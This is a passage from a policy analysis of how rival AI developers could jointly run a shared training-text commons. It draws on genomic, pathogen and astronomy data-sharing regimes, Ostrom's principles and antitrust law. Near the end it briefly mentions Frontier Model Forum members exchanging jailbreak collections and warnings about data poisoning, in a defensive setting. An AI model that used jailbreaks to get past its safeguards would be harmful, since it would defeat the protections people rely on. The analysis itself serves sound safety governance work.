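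Users must report any breach within 24 hours. The committee's chair then establishes what happened, takes immediate steps to protect the data and arranges a remedy. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, or about 0.1%. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes one case in which a dataset included someone who had withdrawn from the study. NIH asked all 49 users who had downloaded it to destroy their copies and every analysis based on them, and confirmed that they had.

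The low rate may understate violations, because it counts only the 38 cases NIH learned of. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that NIH learns of violations from researchers' progress updates, self-reports and whistleblowers. It does not proactively check whether users follow specific security rules, such as encrypting the data. Companies in a race would have stronger reasons than university scientists not to report violations, so a commons that relied on self-reporting would probably miss more of them.

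Destroying a dataset also does not remove what a trained model has learned from it. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits researchers from sharing generative models trained on controlled-access human genomes, or the parameters of those models. The rule treats a model as a possible way to recover its training data. A similar rule for text would be sensible for a restricted tier of hazardous documents. It would also keep out developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they could not release a model trained on that tier.

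Political control is another weakness. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 2 April, barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using its controlled-access repositories from 4 April. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that NIH was also ending ongoing projects there (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). There are serious security reasons for such a rule, and GAO describes American intelligence warnings about foreign governments collecting genomic data. But a commons meant to ease competition between American and Chinese developers could not work if one government could expel the other side's members at two days' notice. An exclusion list held in several countries would be less exposed to this risk than a restricted archive held in one.

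NIH has since proposed extending controlled access to more kinds of human data, including data on proteins and images of faces. The draft was published in the Federal Register (2025) for comment until March 2026. For access to count as controlled, a repository would have to review each request in advance, authenticate the applicant's identity, restrict sharing with the listed countries and meet a recognised security standard. Asking users to register and giving them non-binding guidance would not qualify.

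### GISAID and dangerous pathogen data

GISAID, a database best known for influenza and coronavirus sequences, falls between open and controlled access. It opened in 2008 after a dispute over bird flu. Indonesia had stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization, objecting that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Scientists in many countries also feared that better-equipped laboratories would publish findings from their sequences first.

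The open archives had no remedy for either complaint, but GISAID's terms addressed the second. Users register under their own names, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and agree not to share the sequences outside the system. Contributors keep their rights. These terms persuaded laboratories that would not have used an open archive, and during the COVID-19 pandemic GISAID became the main collection of coronavirus genomes, with more than 15 million.

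The terms also gave GISAID's managers wide discretion. In 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter calling for coronavirus sequences to go into the open archives, partly because the ban on redistribution made it hard to publish an analysis together with its data. Chinese scientists had uploaded sequences from the Wuhan market linked to many early COVID-19 cases, and in March 2023 an international group reported finding genetic traces of raccoon dogs in them. GISAID accused the group of breaking its terms and suspended their access. The following month the journal *Science* reported that other researchers had lost access after disagreements with GISAID and that outsiders struggled to find out who governed the organisation. GISAID's power to exclude people who broke its rules had won contributors' trust, but users came to distrust the organisation because they could not see who made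 those decisions or appeal to anyone independent.

All these restrictions protect patients or contributors, while keeping dangerous knowledge out of AI models is a newer aim. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025. Many of those genomes are still in the open archives, and because Evo 2's parameters are public, anyone with the skill can train it further on them.

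In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* to control some of this data at its source. Their Biosecurity Data Levels are modeled on the safety levels for biology laboratories. Most biological data would stay open, and access would tighten as the data became more useful for designing dangerous pathogens. The main concern is experimental data on how changes to a virus's genes affect traits such as its ability to spread.

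Under such a scheme, a steward has to assign a sequence's level before its first release, because the sequence can't be recalled once it is in three mirrored archives and on thousands of hard drives. Daily release in the Bermuda style leaves almost no time for that, whereas NIH's draft policy gives researchers up to six months to clean and check human genomic data. A text commons that screens for hazards would need a similar pause between collecting documents and releasing them.

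### What carries over to text

The Bermuda Principles worked because nearly every laboratory in the project depended on public or charitable money, most of it from two funders who agreed with each other. Celera had private investors, so nobody could make it join. Public funders have similar leverage over university groups, open developers that need subsidised computing power and national projects such as South Korea's, but the companies leading the AI race, like Celera, don't depend on their money.

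The other advantage was that most participants did not sell sequences. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe how the drug company Merck paid Waterston's laboratory, from 1994, to sequence fragments of human genes and place them in GenBank within 48 hours. Merck received no special access. It sold drugs and worried that other companies' patents on gene fragments would obstruct its research, so it gained from making the fragments free to everyone. NVIDIA has a similar reason to support shared AI data, since it sells chips to whoever trains on it. It is less clear whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit. They don't sell their training data, but they do sell models shaped by how that data was prepared.

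A genome is also easier to check than a corpus. If two laboratories sequence the same DNA and get different results, the disagreement points to an error, but two competent teams that filter the same crawl will produce different corpora without either being wrong. A commons could still test whether members apply an agreed exclusion list by giving two of them the same sample of documents and comparing what each removes, much as the genome centres planned to reassemble each other's data.

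Ownership is a harder problem. The genome centres could put their sequences in the public domain because they had produced them. Most of the text in a web crawl belongs to people who have not agreed to share it, so AI developers could not make a Bermuda-style promise for it even if they all wanted to. They could make one for what they produce themselves, such as quality scores, hazard labels and lists of duplicates. They could release these early, mark them as unfinished and let rivals correct them.

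## What shared astronomy archives show about credit, standards and screening

Astronomers also share data with their rivals, but usually later than the genome centres did. The team that proposed an observation gets the data first, and then anyone can use it. Separate archives follow common formats, and one new observatory runs a security filter on what it releases.

### A head start for the observers

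An exclusive-use period is a fixed time in which only the team that proposed an observation may use the resulting data. It protects the team's credit for the idea, since a group with more staff could publish first if the data became public at once. Proposals can take substantial work. The astronomer Eilat Glikman estimated that her first successful proposal for the Hubble Space Telescope took two weeks of full-time work (WRKF, 2023).

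The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) runs science operations for the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes. Hubble teams normally have exclusive access to their data for six months from the day it enters the archive, according to STScI's *HST Data Rights and Duplications*. Webb teams have twelve months, according to the STScI's *JWST Key Policies* for proposals due in September 2026. On both telescopes, large programmes and "treasury" programmes, which collect data for many later studies, have no exclusive period unless the team justifies one. Other teams can ask for a shorter period or give it up, and some do so to improve their chances of winning telescope time. The figures in *STScI Announces the JWST Cycle 5 General Observer Program* (2026) imply that at least 28% of the hours awarded in that round will produce data that is public immediately.

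The period of exclusive access to Webb data has been in dispute since 2022. That August the White House told agencies that, by the end of 2025, the data behind publications from federally funded research must be free as soon as the research is published. *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data* (Bartels, 2022) reported that NASA was considering going further and opening all the data it funds without delay. Alessandra Aloisi of STScI told Bartels that this would help researchers who lack the resources to apply for telescope time, and would let people planning new observations see existing data sooner. The astronomer Jason Wright objected that teams would rush to publish before others did. He expected this to lower the quality of research and hurt researchers with other duties, according to Horizons' *No more data protection for the James Webb Space Telescope?* (2023). NASA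 also could not act alone, because its agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies specified one year of exclusive access.

STScI surveyed astronomers, then asked a committee that included Wright to advise by July 2024 on shorter but nonzero exclusive-access periods. The default for Webb data is still twelve months.

Hubble offers some evidence on who was right, because STScI halved its exclusive-access period from twelve months to six for observations from late 2017. In *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive*, Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues (2025) measured how long each observing programme took to produce its first paper. In Hubble's early years, half of the programmes had one within about 2.1 years of their last observation. After the cut, the figure was about 1.6 years, but it had been falling slowly for a long time, and Shaw and colleagues found no clear effect of the new rule.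 Aloisi said STScI had not heard more complaints from astronomers whose rivals had published first.

Both findings come from the institute that made the change, and neither measures the quality of the papers. Still, the typical gap between the observations and the first paper is now about three times the exclusive period. Most teams therefore publish after their exclusive access has ended, and rivals usually haven't published first.

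A text commons could offer the same terms to a developer that paid to digitise a library or clean a difficult source. Six months of exclusive access would probably be long enough to train a model on the text before rivals could. The steward could screen the text for hazards during those months, although the contributor might already be training on it. It would be safer for founders to start with a short period, because a long one may be hard to shorten later. Webb's users have so far kept theirs despite four years of pressure to shorten it.

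### How much use archived data gets

STScI's archive holds data from more than 20 NASA missions. Shaw and colleagues, who work there, found over 37,000 refereed articles that had analysed these data. For Hubble and Webb, they classed a paper as archival if none of its authors had belonged to the team that made the observations. A paper that drew on several observing programmes counted as partly archival if its authors had been on the team for only some of them.

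By 1998, eight years after launch, archival papers from Hubble had begun to outnumber those by the original teams. Shaw and colleagues give the current ratio as more than three to one in their abstract and more than two to one in the text, where they include partly archival papers. STScI's *By the Numbers* counts 1,072 papers from Hubble and 760 from Webb in total for 2024. About a third of Webb's papers come from outside the original teams, although it began science operations in July 2022 and most teams have a year's head start on the data.

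These counts may understate reuse, because one shared author is enough to credit a paper to the original team, even decades later. But they measure how often astronomers reuse data, not how much they learn from it. Nobody can say how many of the papers exist because of the archive, since there is no similarly powerful telescope with a closed archive to compare with.

*MAST's Impact* (STScI, 2026), written by the archive's staff, argues that the benefits extend to well-funded archives in other fields. Whether they do depends on what the archive supplies. STScI removes instrument effects, calibrates the data and documents where it came from, so researchers can use an observation without knowing the camera's faults. A raw web crawl has had no such treatment, so the Hubble figures are better evidence for a finished, well-documented corpus than for a larger collection of web pages.

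### Paying or working for early access

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey has mapped the sky since 2000, first from New Mexico and later from Chile as well. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation pays part of the cost, and member universities and institutes pay much of the rest. Their scientists can use new data as soon as the survey processes it. They announce their projects to the other members before publishing, so colleagues can join or point out an overlap. Everyone else typically waits a year or two for the next numbered release.

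Each release contains the earlier data as well as the new, and the old releases stay online. This helped when the eighth release, in 2011, gave slightly wrong positions for stars in part of the sky. The ninth release corrected them, and anyone who had recorded which release they used could tell whether to repeat their work. A text commons would likewise need to keep fixed, numbered snapshots of its corpus, so that developers could tell which of their models had been trained on a faulty one.

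Sloan's members pay for early access to data, not permanent control of it, which deals with free riding fairly well. An institution that refuses to pay still gets the data later. The arrangement works because astronomers badly want new data early. Leading AI developers have their own crawlers, so they would pay little for early access to web pages, but they might pay for early access to newly digitised books.

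The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began sending public alerts in February 2026, gives scientists in the United States and Chile automatic rights to its data because the United States paid for most of the observatory and Chile hosts it. Groups elsewhere earn rights by contributing software, staff, computing or time on other telescopes instead of money. *Rubin Operations Status* (Blum, 2023) described Britain as a key partner in operations. Data centres in Britain and France receive copies of the raw images.

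According to Rubin Observatory (2026), anyone may use and share its alerts, which are short notices about objects that have appeared, moved or changed in brightness. Only holders of Rubin data rights can search the database behind the alerts directly, but they may share what they find there. Most other products, including the full images, are restricted to rights holders, and the annual data releases become public after two years.

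Exchanging work for access looks like the easiest of these arrangements to transfer to text. A small developer or a university may have no money for fees but could test filters or check documents in a language that few other members read. The steward would have to decide how much access each kind of work earns, and members would argue about it. The steward should also share safety tools with everyone, without requiring work in return, as Rubin does with its alerts, because an exclusion list does more good when non-members use it too.

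### Common formats for separate archives

The International Virtual Observatory Alliance, which national projects founded in 2002, writes standards that let astronomers search many archives as if they were one. Each archive keeps its own data and software and adds a layer that answers standard requests. In the simplest request, called Cone Search, a program sends a sky position and a radius, and the archive returns every catalogued object within that circle.

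The reply comes as a table in a common format. Each column carries a unit and a label from a shared vocabulary, so a program can find a star's brightness in visible light even when the columns are named differently in each catalogue. A registry lists the archives and the types of request each one supports. Most images use an older format called FITS, which stores a picture with a description of when, where and how the telescope took it.

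The alliance cannot force archives to adopt its standards. It expects at least two working implementations of a standard before approving it, which helps to exclude standards that are impractical. STScI staff help develop the standards, and partner archives in Canada and Europe hold copies of the Hubble and Webb data. Shaw and colleagues count 3,365 papers that combined data from two or more of STScI's missions, about 10% of the total. Those missions share one archive, however, so the figure is better evidence of scientists' interest in combining data than of what the alliance's standards achieve.

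AI developers already have common file formats for text but lack agreed labels, so a page that one developer labels "medical" or "high quality" may not meet another's definition. A shared vocabulary for language, legal terms and hazard level would let members combine their work without handing over their documents, and they would lose little competitive advantage by adopting it.

Searching across separate archives would help AI training less than it helps astronomy, because an astronomer often needs a few objects from each archive, whereas a developer needs the whole corpus in one place. Standard requests would be more useful for checks, such as asking every member at once whether it holds a document its author has withdrawn.

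### Screening images for secret satellites

Rubin photographs the southern sky every few nights and aims to issue alerts within about 60 seconds of taking each image. Its images can also show American spy satellites. KBIA's *This powerful space telescope could be a national secure risk* (2024), an interview with the journalist Ross Andersen, describes how the observatory's director, Željko Ivezić, negotiated with a US agency through intermediaries without learning which agency it was.

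Andersen dates those talks to early 2023, but planning had begun earlier. Under the design in Rubin Observatory (2021), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would have checked every alert against its own list of satellites, and officials could have held some images for up to 30 days. *Rubin Observatory Data Security Standards Implementation* (O'Mullane, Allbery and colleagues, 2023) describes the later plan, which is to delay all full images for a short time and filter the alerts.

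Each image travels over an encrypted link from Chile to the SLAC laboratory in California, where it stays in a separate encrypted store for 80 hours. Observatory staff can use it during that time if their jobs require it. The image then moves to normal storage, where rights holders can see it. The funding agencies can extend the hold for particular images. The hold was 30 days during telescope testing, and Rubin Observatory's *Information Sharing during Commissioning* (2025) dates the change to 20 August 2025.

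The alerts can't wait 80 hours, because an exploding star may fade before other telescopes turn to it. Software therefore compares each new image with an older one of the same area and lists everything that has changed. It sends the list to a separate service that holds a catalogue of satellites. As Rubin Observatory's *Application Information* explains, the service returns only the detections that match no satellite, and Rubin issues alerts only for those. If the service breaks down, no alerts go out. The service keeps the catalogue in memory and never writes it to disk.

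A second rule covers satellites missing from the catalogue. Rubin issues no alert for anything that moves faster than 10 degrees a day against the stars, or whose speed it can't determine. The rule also blocks alerts for some fast asteroids, so the plan includes a secure way to tell the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid observations, about any that might hit the Earth.

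O'Mullane and colleagues put the cost of all the security measures at $4.4 million to build and $12.1 million to run for ten years. The running cost, about $1.2 million a year, is roughly twice Common Crawl's total spending in 2023. The observatory also had to meet 108 federal security requirements, and it met 72 of them in 2021.

In images from an earlier telescope, software from the US Air Force's research laboratory blacked out a broad strip around anything that might be a satellite, according to *The Pan-STARRS1 Surveys* (2016). The strips slowed down the scientists' analysis until the Air Force dropped the requirement in December 2011. The project had kept the untouched originals, so it could process the early images again without the strips. A text steward might also find that a filter was wrong, which is a second reason, besides building safety filters, to store what it removes.

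Rubin's rule of releasing only what has passed the check would suit a text commons. A failed hazard filter would only delay the next snapshot. Keeping the list secret would be harder. Rubin's filter accepts requests only from inside SLAC, but a text steward would have to answer rival developers, who could test documents against the filter much as they could against a list of fingerprints. Running the filter as a service would at least let the steward see who was sending queries and limit the number.

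Once the 80 hours are over, Rubin's users can also check what the filter held back by comparing the full images with the alerts. A text commons could not offer this check because it would never release the hazardous documents, so the steward would have to let independent experts inspect what it had removed.

### Why astronomers accept these terms

Telescope time is scarce, so the institutions that award it can set conditions such as data sharing. In the round of Webb telescope proposals that STScI reported for 2024, astronomers submitted 8.6 proposals for every one that could be accepted. Teams that dislike the conditions have little practical alternative, since they could hardly build a comparable telescope. An AI developer that disliked a commons' terms could crawl the web itself, so the steward would need to offer something else, such as time on public supercomputers.

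Sky data also has little commercial value. An astronomer who loses a head start may lose a paper and some recognition, and a six-month period is roughly proportionate to that loss. A developer could lose customers, so it might demand a longer period or keep its best text out of the pool. Head starts and credit should therefore work better for universities and open developers than for the companies leading the race.

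The risk of misuse also differs. Andersen says even the best astronomers couldn't work out a satellite's current position from a three-day-old image. That may be too strong, since hobbyists have long tracked secret satellites and predicted their paths days ahead, but the information does lose value whenever a satellite changes its orbit. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous stay useful for years, so a delay alone would not prevent their misuse.

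Astronomers can open their archives across political divides because most sky data is harmless. Scientists of any nationality may propose observations with Webb, even though NASA is not allowed to work bilaterally with China. Rubin is much stricter about its satellite catalogue. Rubin Observatory's *Security* lets a deputy director grant server access to US citizens who need it, but requires two government agencies to vet anyone else. It would be hard to persuade Chinese developers to accept a hazard list under similar rules, because a foreign government would decide who could see what was missing from their training data.

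## Setting the rules for members

Since developers can crawl the web themselves, a text commons needs rules that they would agree to and keep. The obvious starting point is the eight principles that Elinor Ostrom published in 1990 after studying shared fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and groundwater basins. The institutions that lasted tended to follow these principles, unlike those that failed.

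### A charter in eight clauses

Garrido-Merchán restates the principles for AI in general. Founders could adapt them into the following charter for a text corpus, although other charters would fit the principles equally well.

| Ostrom's principle | Clause for a text commons |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Any organisation that trains language models may join. The rules cover everything a member pretrains on, including its private text. |
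| Rules that suit local conditions, and contributions that match benefits | Members pay dues in proportion to the computing power they use for training, or do work of equal value. |
| Most of those affected can help change the rules | Developers, authors and independent safety experts vote as three separate groups. A change needs a majority in each. |
| Monitoring | The steward appoints auditors, rotates them between members and pays them from common funds. |
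| Penalties that rise with the offence | A warning comes first, then loss of votes, loss of a deposit, suspension and expulsion. |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | An independent panel rules within 30 days. A disputed document stays out of training until then. |
| Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise | The steward takes a recognised legal form, such as a foundation or cooperative, and consults competition authorities before binding rules take effect. |
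| Smaller bodies nested within larger ones | National and language bodies check and label their own text. They may exclude more than the common list requires, but not less. |

The boundary clause matters most for safety, because without it members could still get the excluded papers from their own crawls and train on them. Leading developers would probably resist this clause most, because it lets auditors see data that the developers keep secret even from their customers.

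If members got votes in proportion to their dues, the richest developers would decide everything. Garrido-Merchán describes the same problem in online organisations that give the most votes to whoever holds the most digital tokens. If every developer had one vote, a company could set up small affiliates to vote with it. Having separate groups vote reduces both risks, but each group can then block any change. Waiting for every group to agree would be too slow for a newly discovered hazard, so the safety experts should be able to add a document to the exclusion list at once, with a full vote later on whether it stays there.

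In Ostrom's cases, the monitors were users or people who answered to them. Fishers can watch each other's boats, but rival developers will not open their corpora to each other. They need outside auditors who are neither chosen nor paid by the member under audit. The dispute panel should be independent of the steward. GISAID lost its users' trust partly because they could not appeal its decisions to anyone else.

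Nesting is useful because no central steward can read every language. Tarkowski and Warso describe ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes in 49 languages that hundreds of researchers built together. The main obstacle to adding more languages was a lack of fluent contributors. A central steward would similarly struggle to recognise a dangerous laboratory protocol in Amharic. Some communities also want control over text or recordings in their own language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit, wrote its own licence for the voice recordings donated to it. A national body could misuse its powers to censor political writing, so any extra exclusions it makes should apply only to its own releases.

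### Whether evidence from fisheries applies

One objection to applying Ostrom's findings to a corpus is that she studied local resources that people could use up. Copying does not use up a corpus, but Garrido-Merchán points out that a neglected corpus loses quality, picks up test questions and drifts from what its authors agreed to. He also cites a large study of open-source software by Charles Schweik and Robert English, which found that clear governance and active maintenance helped to distinguish lasting projects from abandoned ones. Software is not local and does not get used up, so at least some of Ostrom's findings hold more widely.

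This answers the objection for upkeep, but not for safety. Fishers who take too much eventually run out of fish, so they have a reason to agree on strict limits. But if a language model helps somebody make a weapon, most of the victims will be outside the commons, so members could follow all eight principles and still agree on a weak exclusion list. Giving votes to authors and safety experts is meant to prevent that, although authors may care more about payment than about weapons.

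The number of members is less of a problem. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the group that matters most is small enough for its members to know each other. But they are rivals with a great deal of money at stake, and they can't see what the others are doing.

### When a member restores excluded documents

Suppose a developer worries that its model is weak at virology and puts 40,000 excluded papers back into a corpus of four billion documents. One document in 100,000 is now forbidden. An auditor who checks n documents at random will find at least one of the papers with this probability:

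1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

The probability reaches 95% at about 300,000 documents, few enough for a computer to check easily by comparing fingerprints. The calculation assumes that the papers are exact copies and that the developer shows the auditor the files it actually trained on, which is still hard to verify. An employee may be more likely than an auditor to expose a deliberate breach, so the charter should let staff report directly to the panel.

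If a developer has not started training, a private warning is enough for a first offence. The developer deletes the papers, pays for a second audit and loses some staff time. If it has already trained the model, it should also have to retrain without the papers, or hold the model back until independent tests show that it lacks the dangerous knowledge. Either could cost far more than a fine, which gives developers a strong reason to hide a breach they discover late. The charter should therefore punish members less if they report themselves.

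After a second breach, the developer loses its vote for a year and the steward informs the other members. This costs it influence over the rules and some of its rivals' trust. A third breach, or a deliberate first one, costs it a deposit that it paid on joining. If the developer cares only about money, the deposit D deters cheating when

D > G / q

where G is what the developer expects to gain and q is the probability that somebody catches it. If restoring the papers is worth $5 million and the probability is 50%, the deposit has to exceed $10 million. Nobody knows what G would be in practice. In a close race it could be more than any deposit a company would agree to pay.

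Suspension cuts a member off from new snapshots, early access to newly digitised books and any computing time the commons provides. Expulsion makes the loss permanent, but it may do the developer little harm. An expelled member could keep the snapshots it had already downloaded, and most text stays useful for years. A new crawl the size of August 2026's adds only about 1% to Common Crawl's archive, and the former member could collect the newest pages with its own crawler. It would also be free to ignore the exclusion list, so expulsion could leave the public less safe than a long suspension would.

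Garrido-Merchán finds that AI commons in general have few ways to punish free riders short of excluding them. The charter could make exclusion a harsher penalty by ending a member's licence for every snapshot when its membership ends and requiring it to delete its copies. Deletion would be hard to check, and any models already trained on the text would remain.

A stronger option is to keep the most valuable text on the steward's own computers. Finland's health-data authority, Findata, gives researchers with permits access to its data through a secure system called Kapseli. To do the same for pretraining, the steward would need enough computing power to train models, which only a government or a very rich donor could provide. The steward could then punish a member that broke the rules by cutting off its access, which wouldn't work if the member had its own copy of the text.

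### Paying for curation

Suppose five developers would each gain $1 million a year from expert review of hazardous text, and the review costs $2 million. The group would gain $5 million, so the review is worth doing, but no developer would pay for it alone, and each would do best if the other four paid. More generally, if n members each gain b from work that costs c, the work is worthwhile for the group when nb > c, but no member will do it alone when b < c.

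The steward could withhold the results from anyone who had not paid. That would be reasonable for a quality filter, but not for the exclusion list, which non-members should use too. Another possible remedy is a licence that obliges users to share whatever they build, but Tarkowski and Warso warn that such terms may no longer apply once a developer has trained a model on the text.

Dues are the simplest source of money. If they rise with the computing power a member uses for training, the largest developers pay the most. Small members can contribute work instead, as foreign groups do at the Rubin Observatory. But a member who pays a large share of the budget can threaten to leave. Capping each member's share would help.

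The steward could also sell services. Wikimedia Enterprise charges large commercial users for a more convenient feed of Wikipedia's content, while the encyclopedia stays free for everyone. A text commons could charge for fast updates and technical support. However, companies that run their own crawlers might not buy these services. A steward that depended on sales would also have a reason to spend money on what customers want before funding hazard reviews.

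Public money suits the hazard reviews best, since they also benefit people who never train a model. The reviews need not cost much, judging by the Rubin Observatory's spending on data security, although finding hazards across billions of documents might cost more. Governments can also attach conditions to their funding, as South Korea did when it made its national AI teams share data. But they can withdraw the money or use it to influence the steward. The safest budget would therefore use public funds to pay for the exclusion list and audits, dues for the corpus, and fees for extra services.

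### What the commons owes to authors

Ostrom's principles mostly protect users from each other, while Tarkowski and Warso's six principles for AI datasets focus more on protecting authors, and the people the data describes, from the users.

| Open Future's principle | What it would mean for a text commons | Nearest principle of Ostrom's |
|---|---|---|
| Share as much as possible within necessary limits | A stated reason for every restriction | Clear boundaries |
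| Be transparent about the data | A public description of every source, even when the text itself is closed | Monitoring |
| Respect the choices of authors and the people described | A way to refuse, if possible for some uses and not others | None |
| Protect the commons | Money or work from companies that profit from it, and fair pay for people who label data | Contributions that match benefits |
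| Maintain quality | Removal of illegal and discriminatory material, and labels on AI-generated text | Monitoring, which covers the state of the resource as well as its users |
| Set up a trusted institution and involve the community | A steward that shares decisions with the people affected | Participation in changing the rules |

Ostrom's list describes what lasting institutions had in common, whereas Tarkowski and Warso's list for Open Future recommends what new ones should do, with examples such as Wikipedia and the speech collection Common Voice. Tarkowski and Warso want the steward to monitor how people use the data and enforce the licences, but they don't include rising penalties, a procedure for disputes or nested bodies. A charter for rival developers needs those three parts of Ostrom's list, as well as the right of authors to refuse, which is in Open Future's.

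Ostrom's list begins with deciding who may use a resource, while Open Future's begins with sharing and requires a reason for any restriction. A text commons could apply Open Future's default to ordinary text and Ostrom's to anything hazardous. Tarkowski and Warso would accept this, since they allow for "gated" access, in which users identify themselves and ask permission.

The right to refuse has legal limits too. According to Tarkowski and Warso, EU copyright law lets academic researchers carry out text and data mining on any work they can lawfully access, even if its owner objects. Commercial developers have to respect an objection if it is machine-readable. A steward serving both groups would need to record each objection and apply it only to the members it binds.

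### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading developers already have one small arrangement of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about serious risks. The Forum had spent about a year defining the agreement's scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

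The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The flaws include data poisoning, so members can already warn each other about poisoned documents. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for what members learn, all related to safety or security. A text commons could borrow this restriction to stop a member from improving its own corpus with what it learned about a rival's sources through an audit or a shared warning.

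In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to prepare guidance and test data on how models should respond to dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, a task close to defining hazardous text. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. It says the exchanges have improved safety at member firms but gives no figures, and no outside party has published an evaluation.

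None of these three accounts mentions penalties, outside audits or voting rights for anyone except the companies. The agreement may not need them, because a member loses little by telling a rival about a new attack. But an exclusion list would require members to train on less text, which would give them a reason to cheat.

The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had been conservative in discussing how to identify distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. They had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* attributes this caution to antitrust law. It was written by people who advised the sponsors of a bill to change that law.

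### When competition law allows joint rules

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", examining in detail whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. Safety carries little weight in that analysis. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

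Much of what a text commons would do should pass this test. Members who share the cost of a crawl, agree on labels or warn each other about poisoned pages can still compete on their models. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about safety cooperation between AI companies in *AI & Antitrust*, and one suggested that a standard-setting organisation might work within current law. The lawyer Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

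An exclusion list carries more risk, because it is an agreement not to use something. It would be easier to defend if independent experts chose the documents, recorded the hazard in each one and let non-members use the list. If members also removed text that merely made their models better at programming, the list would be harder to defend, because they would be agreeing to sell weaker products. Just Security warns that an agreement to hold back products could count as a limit on output, which may be illegal regardless of its purpose.

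Agreeing not to pay for data would be even more dangerous. A developer can decide on its own that a publisher's archive isn't worth the price, but developers that agree not to pay, or agree on a maximum price, form a buyers' cartel. In 1948 the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to California sugar refiners that had agreed on what to pay farmers for beets. In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million, partly for agreeing not to pay the companies that dismantle old cars. A steward that buys books for its members should therefore negotiate openly, leave members free to make their own deals, and keep each member's prices hidden from the others.

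Punishing members also carries a legal risk, because competitors who jointly cut off another company may be organising a boycott. In 1985 the US Supreme Court decided that expelling a member from a buyers' cooperative was not automatically illegal, but would be more suspect if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that businesses needed in order to compete. If members of a text commons could easily crawl the web themselves, expelling one would carry fairly little legal risk but would also be a weak penalty. If the commons became the only source of good text, expulsion would be a stronger deterrent but harder to defend in court.

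**Guidance in the United States.** The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC listed information and data sharing among the subjects that might need new guidance. When Just Security's article appeared in the summer, the agencies had issued nothing on AI security.

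Companies can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. A 1993 law also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and production ventures, and limits the damages paid by ventures that notify the government in advance. Just Security calls these routes too slow or too formal for urgent threats. They would suit a text commons better, because it would have a written contract and months of preparation anyway.

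A letter from an agency does not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on a slowdown (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The plaintiffs rely on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The founders of a commons should expect plaintiffs to cite their announcements too.

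**A proposed exemption.** The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026 by a Democrat and a Republican, would protect two kinds of cooperation between companies. They could exchange information and assistance, including data, to reduce listed risks such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. They could also agree to limit the training or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they notified the Justice Department first. The protection for exchanges would not cover price-fixing or boycotts.

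An exclusion list confined to weapons-related text could fit the second part of the bill. A general corpus would not, because the exclusive purpose must be to reduce the listed risks, and any other purpose may account for only an insubstantial part of what the companies do. An agreement not to pay authors would not fit either. Members would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith, and the government could still seek to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

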